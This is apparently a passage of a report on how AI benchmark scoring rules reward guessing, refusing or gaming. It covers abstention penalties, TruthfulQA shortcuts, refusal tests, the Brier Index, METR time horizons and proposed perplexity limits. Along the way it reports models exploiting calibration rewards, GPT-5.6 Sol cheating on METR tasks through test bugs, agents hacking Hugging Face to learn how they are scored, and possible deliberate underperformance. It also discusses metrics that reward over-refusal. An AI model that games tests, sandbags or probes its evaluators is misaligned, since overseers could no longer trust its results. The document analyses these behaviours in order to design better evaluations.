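Kalai and colleagues, however, had wanted the main benchmarks to change, because they thought extra hallucination tests would have little effect while the main benchmarks went on rewarding guesses. Artificial Analysis has made that change only partly in its own overall ranking. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience a weight of 15%. A refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, has a weight of 10%, and a model still loses nothing by guessing on it.

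### Objections to the penalty

One objection is that models may not follow the stated rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on 1,000 questions, using half of the questions to compare prompt wordings. At a 75% threshold, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of abstentions from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share slightly, by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. Without the line, the models also abstained less at the higher threshold. Some declined a question at a low threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if the model's confidence stays the same.

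The models might have misjudged how likely they were to be right, so Moon also told them the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to give it. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

These models were small, mostly with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The four frontier models in the 2026 study did abstain more as the threshold rose, with one exception. Moon's result is still a good reason not to treat a high abstention rate as proof that a model is weighing its confidence, since a change of wording can produce the same rate. Moon recommends also reporting whether a model's decisions respond to the threshold and which questions it chooses to answer.

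The rule itself is open to objections. Kalai and colleagues accept that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model could do well on the test and still guess too much in ordinary use. Sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves no room for a hedged answer such as "I think it was 1987, but check". The right penalty also depends on the task. Artificial Analysis thinks models should never make up facts but sees value in coding attempts that might fail, where the user can run the code to check.

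### Training a model to state its confidence

A benchmark can ask for an answer and the probability that it is right. Humanity's Last Exam reports a calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get every answer wrong and still have a calibration error of zero if it gave each answer 0% confidence.

Training a model to minimise the Brier score of its confidence in its own answers can reward it for giving wrong answers. Suppose a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. If it reports 60%, its expected Brier score is 0.24. If it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and reports 0%, its score is 0, which is perfect. The Brier score is strictly proper only if the forecaster can't influence the event, as in weather forecasting, but a model can make its own answer wrong.

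*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models trained on rewards of this kind exploited them, often by abstaining, which the experiments counted as a wrong answer. Abstentions generally rose as accuracy fell, but this is weaker evidence of a deliberate strategy than it seems, because every extra abstention lowers accuracy by definition. Stronger evidence is that a logarithmic reward designed to remove any benefit from wrong answers did not produce the behaviour.

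The abstention rule suggests one way to close the loophole. Kalai and colleagues also describe it as a reward, where a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns $t$ and a wrong answer earns 0, which leads to the same decisions. Now suppose a test uses every threshold from 0 to 1 equally often. A model that behaves as if its confidence were $p$, when its real chance of being right is $q$, gets an average of

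$$\int_0^p q\,dt + \int_p^1 t\,dt = \frac{1+q^2}{2} - \frac{(p-q)^2}{2}$$

The first part of the score grows with the chance of being right, so a model scores higher by giving its best answer. The second part is a Brier-style penalty for misjudging its confidence. The model whose best answer has a 60% chance of being right scores 0.68 on average if it is honest and 0.50 if it is wrong on purpose.

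### TruthfulQA and its revision

TruthfulQA, introduced in 2021, has 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common misconceptions. It was designed for models to write their own answers, but many researchers used the multiple-choice version, which lists one correct answer with four or five incorrect ones. Several of the incorrect options are often paraphrases of each other. Because only one option is correct, two options that mean the same thing must both be wrong, so a test-taker can rule them out without knowing anything about the subject.

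*Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few rules for choosing answers could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions. A working version got about two thirds right, compared with 22% for random guessing. Turner had shown the benchmark's maintainers a draft, and they published a revision on 15 January 2025, a day before the critique appeared. The revision, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025), offered one correct and one incorrect answer per question, which the maintainers tried to match in format and length.

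Evans and colleagues also checked whether the old results still held. Models performed similarly on both versions, though nearly all did better on the new one, which has only two options. Evans and colleagues reasoned that if models had been using the extra options as clues, capable models should have done better on the old version. They concluded that past results were probably valid, but strongly recommended the new version because future models might use those clues.

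This is reasonable evidence that the rankings held up, but moderate use of the shortcuts could go undetected because guessing is easier with two options. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest would score 60% with five options and 75% with two. If it used shortcuts to rule out two of the four incorrect options, its five-option score would rise to 67%, still below 75%.

The revised TruthfulQA still had shortcuts. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model that was trained on the answer options alone and chose correctly 83% of the time without seeing the questions. The maintainers had removed the odd-one-out rule, but the model used other patterns. As with the ETS, the no-skill check had depended on which unskilled answers people thought to try.

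*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) identified some of these patterns. A simple classifier scored 68.9% using only six surface features of each answer, such as its length and number of negations. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is partly natural, since the honest reply to a question about a misconception is often "no", but it means a model could gain points just by preferring "no".

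Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs that most helped the classifier and added some back where this did no harm. The classifier scored 52.2%, close to chance, on the 476 of 790 pairs that remained. Fourteen open models ranked in nearly the same order on the smaller set as on the full set (a rank correlation of 0.915), so earlier comparisons between models may be sounder than the shortcuts suggest.

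A question set that passes one test for shortcuts can still fail a harder one. Other researchers had cleaned HellaSwag, a test of common sense, to produce GoldenSwag. Chandak and colleagues' classifier got 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on the original. The team recommends dropping the options and having the model write its own answer, which a second model then checks against a reference answer. On difficult mathematics problems, this method's agreement with a rule-based checker was 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.26 for multiple choice.

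Chandak and colleagues measured what a system could gain by learning the shortcuts, which doesn't prove that leading models use them when they can see the question. The risk grows if developers train on TruthfulQA or similar data, because the score could then rise without the model becoming more truthful.

Faults also spread when one benchmark reuses another's examples. In HaluEval QA, a hallucination test, invented answers average 11.2 words, while accurate ones average 2.3. The six-feature classifier would rate a random accurate answer above a random invented one about 97% of the time. Of HaluBench's 14,900 test examples, 10,000 come from HaluEval QA, and the classifier does equally well on them.

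Stanford AIMS Lab's *TruthfulQA-MC* contains question-by-question results for 150 models on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Researchers can use these results to recalculate scores without the questions that are easiest to game, but not to find out how the models would have done if each question had offered only two answers.

### Measures that reward not answering

Accuracy rewards models for answering too often, and some safety measures reward them for answering too rarely. Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by everything the model did not get right:

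$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

A model that never answers scores 0%, the best possible result. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%. The next lowest was 12%. To get 1%, a model must decline or partly answer about 99% of the questions it doesn't get right.

The rate can also improve when a model withholds answers it knows. A model that gets 50 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 20/50, or 40%. If it also declined ten of the questions it got right, the rate would fall to 20/60, or 33%.

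Artificial Analysis ranks models by an overall index that includes both accuracy, worth 10 points, and the hallucination rate, worth 5. With these weights, withholding correct answers usually lowers a model's total, but not always. A model with 70 right, 24 wrong and 6 declined earns 7 points for accuracy and 1 for its hallucination rate, a total of 8.00. If it declines five questions it could have answered correctly, the total rises to 8.07. This small gain comes from adding two separate measures. The net score doesn't have this fault, and would drop from 46 to 41.

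Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests can go wrong in the same way. If every request in the test is harmful, a model that refuses everything looks safest. Adding harmless requests fixes this. Suppose a test has 100 of each:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Score on harmful requests alone | Difference between the two rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
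| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0 |
| Refuses nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Mostly tells them apart | 90 | 5 | 90% | 0.85 |

The last column is the Peirce skill score, with a refusal as the forecast and a harmful request as the event. As with tornado warnings, someone still has to decide how many needless refusals to accept to prevent one harmful answer.

A test of harmful compliance can also exaggerate danger if it counts every reply that isn't a refusal as harmful. Suppose one model replies to 40 of 100 harmful requests, but 35 of the replies are too vague or mistaken to help anyone. Another model replies to 20, and all 20 replies would help someone do harm. The first model looks twice as dangerous by this count, even though it gave 5 harmful answers and the second gave 20. A better test counts only the replies that would help someone do harm.

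Another solution is to give credit only for useful work done safely. In 2026, Artificial Analysis included a test of office tasks that counts the objectives an AI agent completes without breaking its rules. An agent that does nothing scores zero, even though it breaks no rules.

### The Brier Index

ForecastBench tests how well AI models estimate the probability of future events. It used to rank them by the Brier score, which many readers find hard to interpret. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, had scored 0.086 and the best models 0.103, and it isn't obvious whether that is a large gap. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced a new headline number:

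$$\text{Brier Index} = \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{average Brier score}}\right) \times 100\%$$

A perfect forecaster gets 100%, and someone who always says 50% gets 50%. The superforecasters got 70.6% and the best models 67.9%.

The original post called the index strictly proper, because it always rises when the Brier score improves. Two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, pointed out the mistake, and the authors withdrew the claim in an addendum dated 5 March 2026. With a single question, forecast $f$ and outcome $o$, the square root undoes the square:

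$$1 - \sqrt{(f-o)^2} = 1 - |f-o|$$

This is the linear score from the first section, under which a forecaster who believes 70% does best by claiming 100%. In general, to get the best expected index, a forecaster has to minimise the expected square root of the average Brier score, which can require a different forecast from minimising the expected Brier score itself.

The problem shrinks as the number of questions grows, because the average Brier score then varies less from its expected value. For a forecaster who believes that each of $N$ independent events has a 70% chance and gives them all the same forecast, the best report is:

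| Number of questions | Report with the best expected Brier Index |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 100% |
| 10 | About 72% |
| 100 | About 70.2% |

ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds of questions, so the incentive to exaggerate should be very small. It would be larger if many questions depended on the same event, since they would then be closer to a single question. Kučinskas and colleagues acknowledge that many forecasting questions are not independent, and chose questions from many subjects and time periods to limit this.

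The argument about the ranking holds for any number of questions because ForecastBench averages the Brier scores first and then applies the formula once to each average. A lower average always gives a higher index, so the order of the models can't change. Taking the square root for each question before averaging would bring back the linear score. If seven out of ten events happened, a forecaster who always said 100% would then score 70% and beat one who always said 70%, with a score of 58%. Under the actual Brier Index, the forecaster who always said 70% wins by 54% to 45%. Epidemic forecasters met the same problem when they considered taking the logarithm of the CRPS after calculating it.

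Because the ranking is unchanged, a team that cares only about its place on the leaderboard has the same incentives as before. But the change of scale does affect trends over time. ForecastBench fits a straight line to the best models' results to estimate when they will match the superforecasters, and progress that is linear on one scale is curved on the other. The switch moved the estimated date from March to May 2027 without any new forecasts. The original Brier scores are still available for download, so readers can fit the line on either scale.

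## Revising an AI safety benchmark step by step

The people who maintain an AI safety benchmark can borrow most of a procedure for correcting it from weather services and epidemic forecasters:

1. Name who will decide, and disclose whether they built the old metric or have models ranked by it.
2. Test the metric with answers that need no skill, with a model that misreports its confidence, and with a model trained to maximise the score.
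3. Estimate how much harm the metric does and what a change would cost.
4. List what users need before looking at which models would come out ahead, as ECMWF did for rain.
5. Apply the new metric to stored answers, then run the models again with the new rule stated.
6. Publish both versions for a stated period, as WMO planned to do with its new scoring grid.
7. Stop updating the old version on a date set in advance, but keep its data available.

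Forecasters offer few good examples of the last step, since weather services tend to add scores rather than retire them.

### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark asks 100 factual questions and ranks models by accuracy, the share of all questions they answer correctly. Model A answers all of them and gets 60 right. Model B answers 70 and gets 55 right. Model A ranks first, although it gives 40 wrong answers and Model B gives 15.

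To estimate the harm, the maintainers have to decide how bad a mistake is. If a right answer is worth 1 point and a mistake costs $c$, the two models tie when

$$60 - 40c = 55 - 15c$$

which gives $c = 0.2$. So B is the better model for anyone who thinks a mistake does more than a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. The maintainers don't need to settle the exact penalty to see that accuracy puts the wrong model first for most users.

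They consider penalties of 1 and 3, which suit users who want an answer only if it is more than 50% or 75% likely to be right. They should then publish something like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong | 40 | 15 |
| Not answered | 0 | 30 |
| Version 1: accuracy | 60 | 55 |
| Version 1 answers, re-scored with a penalty of 1 | 20 | 40 |
| Version 1 answers, re-scored with a penalty of 3 | −60 | 10 |
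| Version 2: penalty stated in every question | New run needed | New run needed |

The first three rows matter most, because readers can use them to work out the score for any other penalty.

A's lead of 5 percentage points in accuracy could easily be luck, because with only 100 questions the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points if the two models' mistakes are unrelated. B's lead of 70 points under a penalty of 3 is less likely to be luck, because it is nearly three times its standard error of 24.

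A's −60 is unfair if its prompt didn't mention the penalty, since wrong answers weren't penalized on the test A took. Suppose A gave 50 answers with 90% confidence and the other 50 with 30% confidence, and these confidence levels were accurate, so 45 and 15 were right. A could have declined the second 50 if the prompt had stated a penalty of 3, and it would have scored 45 − 3 × 5, or 30. That is higher than B's 10, though B might also have declined more questions. The re-scored figure for A describes the net harm its old answers would have done a user, but the maintainers need to run both models again to rank them under the new rule.

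### When no later outcome settles the answer

Forecasters eventually find out whether it rained, but benchmark maintainers often have only a human-written answer key, which can be wrong. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a 2020 general knowledge test, contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating.

A penalty for wrong answers increases the effect of answer-key errors on scores. If the key to the invented benchmark is wrong on six questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 94 on accuracy but only 76 with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer. Maintainers should therefore check the key before they introduce a penalty. For many safety tests, checking won't settle which answer is correct, because reasonable people disagree about whether a reply is harmful.

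Maintainers may also have to decide what counts as success. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task ruled out. Its result depended on how METR treated those attempts:

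| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement. This was more useful than publishing only the standard figure because readers can see that the scoring rule changes the estimate more than twentyfold. Meteorologists sometimes disagree about whether a tornado occurred, but AI evaluators have the added problem that a model can fake its results.

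### Models that nobody can run again

A maintainer who changes only the formula can recalculate old results from stored answers. METR (2026) made this kind of change in early 2026, when it corrected a statistical mistake. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, so it changed the trend as well as the level.

New questions are harder to handle because the old models have never answered them. METR (2026) explained in a progress report that it needed longer tasks because most of those in its original set took people eight hours or less. After the revision, METR (2026) found that the time horizon since 2023 had doubled every 165 days on the old version and every 131 days on the new one, or grown 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold a year. The trend got steeper because the estimates for older models fell. METR had also estimated fewer models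 on the new version, so the two trends covered slightly different sets.

If METR had tested only new models on the new tasks and joined their results to the old ones, nobody could have seen this. The comparison requires running the old models, which developers eventually withdraw. Maintainers should therefore run every important model on the new version of a benchmark before launching that version, and save the full answers.

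Open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, could serve as a fixed reference, like the older model ECMWF uses. Running the same ten models on every version of the benchmark would show how much harder or easier each version is than the others. This works less well for the hardest questions, which the reference models may all fail.

The overlap between versions also has to be shorter than in weather forecasting, because AI benchmarks go out of date faster. METR introduced its new tasks in January 2026, and by June they were too easy to measure the leading models reliably. Only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that results above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*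 (November 2026) that the capabilities METR tracks were getting harder to measure. A two-year overlap could outlast both versions, so six months, or one new generation of models, seems more realistic.

### Questions that leak into training

Developers can train a model on a benchmark's questions, either deliberately or because the questions are in the text they collected, whereas forecasters cannot train on next week's weather. Mistakes in the answer key can reveal training on the questions. To score 99% on MMLU, for example, a model would have to match most of the key's mistakes, which it could hardly do without having seen them.

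Developers can also raise a score without seeing the exact questions. *How to game the METR plot* points out that published descriptions of METR's tasks make it easy to produce similar training examples, and that only 14 tasks covered one important range of task lengths. Many of those tasks involve cybersecurity or machine learning, which developers want their models to be good at anyway. The resulting gains may be real on such tasks but exaggerate the model's improvement at other work.

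Leaked questions make the effect of a new metric harder to interpret. Suppose the maintainers of the invented benchmark introduce a penalty and new questions at the same time, and A's score falls. A may have guessed too often, the new questions may be harder, or A may have memorised some of the old ones. The maintainers can separate these explanations if they first run A on the old questions with the penalty stated, and then on the new ones. Keeping some questions private from the start also helps. If a model does much better on the public questions than on private ones of the same difficulty, it has probably seen the public ones or something close to them.

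Keeping questions private, however, prevents outsiders from checking them for faults the way Turner did with TruthfulQA. One compromise is to publish each set of questions, with the models' answers, when it is retired.

Agents may also try to find out how their evaluators score them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) identified this as the apparent main motive of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Maintainers should still state the penalty, because a model needs it to decide when to answer, but they should keep the answer key and grading software where the agent can't reach them.

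### Developers who choose what to report

CDC scores every FluSight team by the same rule in the same season, but AI developers often run benchmarks themselves and decide which results to publish. After a revision, A's developer could keep advertising its score of 60 from version 1 while B's developer advertised 40 under the new penalty. Both scores would be correct, but a reader who compared them would think A was ahead.

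The simplest protection is a version number, which a maintainer should update after any change to the questions, answer key, instructions or formula, since any of these can change scores. The maintainer should also ask developers to quote the version with every result. METR labels its old and new time horizons as versions 1.0 and 1.1 and keeps both on one page. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, specifies version 1.1 in its study of whether capabilities have accelerated, so readers know which trend it used.

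But developers can still choose not to report results, even when a benchmark has version numbers. AI companies stopped publishing MMLU scores in the year before April 2026, presumably because the scores had stopped rising, according to Understanding AI. This did little harm because MMLU was largely saturated by then. But a benchmark can go out of use this way without its maintainers setting a retirement date, and a developer could stop reporting a safety benchmark after a bad result. Maintainers can reduce this risk by running the tests themselves and marking unreported results as missing.

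Developers control the access needed to run the tests. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of this review, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A maintainer who depends on developers for access can name a decision-maker and a retirement date for the metric, but can't promise that every model will be tested on its replacement.

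### Perplexity, a metric criticised before adoption

In November and December 2026, AI researchers argued about a proposed metric before anyone had built a track record with it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss over $N$ tokens is

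$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

and its perplexity is $e^{\text{loss}}$. This loss is the average log score with the sign reversed, so lower is better. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal's expectation of major new capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

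Perplexity avoids two of the problems above. The next word in a text is a real outcome, so nobody has to write an answer key, and testers can use text that is newer than the models' training data. But developers calculate the loss before the second main stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems and behaving as its developers want. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit, and this is one of them. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

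| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had already noted that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

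In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much this matters, using 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If the same holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because developers who could no longer improve perplexity would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

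Companies are also hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company's software splits the passage into 130 tokens, the loss is 0.92 per token. If another's splits it into 170, the loss is 0.71, and that model appears much closer to the limit. Davidmanheim warned that a simple comparison would put Anthropic at this disadvantage. OpenAI staff answered that adjusting for this would be easy, and dividing by the number of words removes the difference in this example. The companies would also have to use the same text, which they don't do now.

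The second drawback Kaplan lists is that developers could game the metric. The log score is strictly proper, but that protects it only against people who want a better score, and a developer facing a limit would want a worse one. A developer could make a model always put half its probability on a symbol that never appears in the test, which would add log 2, or 0.69, to its loss. A model with a loss of 0.69 would then score 1.38, far worse than GPT-4o, though users could ignore the extra symbol and lose nothing. An auditor would catch such a crude trick, but changes to the training method could be harder to spot. Davidmanheim accepts that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but still thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives.

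The remaining drawback is that a limit covering only the first stage of training gives developers a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that don't do what people intend. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, adds that Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic is also concerned that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

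In addition to loss, Kaplan proposed tracking a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures cover more of what the limit is meant to control, but the capability score also has faults. Kaplan's figures come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Most of the benchmarks in the internal version are private, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the index's creator. A developer could also make a model underperform on these benchmarks to stay below a limit. Kaplan suggested placing outside auditors inside the companies to verify the measurements, which would help with both problems.

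Both companies would be subject to the limit they are helping to design, much as FluSight's teams helped write the rules used to rank them. Nobody has yet said who would decide on the limit. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea on 30 November, but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The companies can still change the metric easily, because no developer has yet trained a model to stay within the limit.
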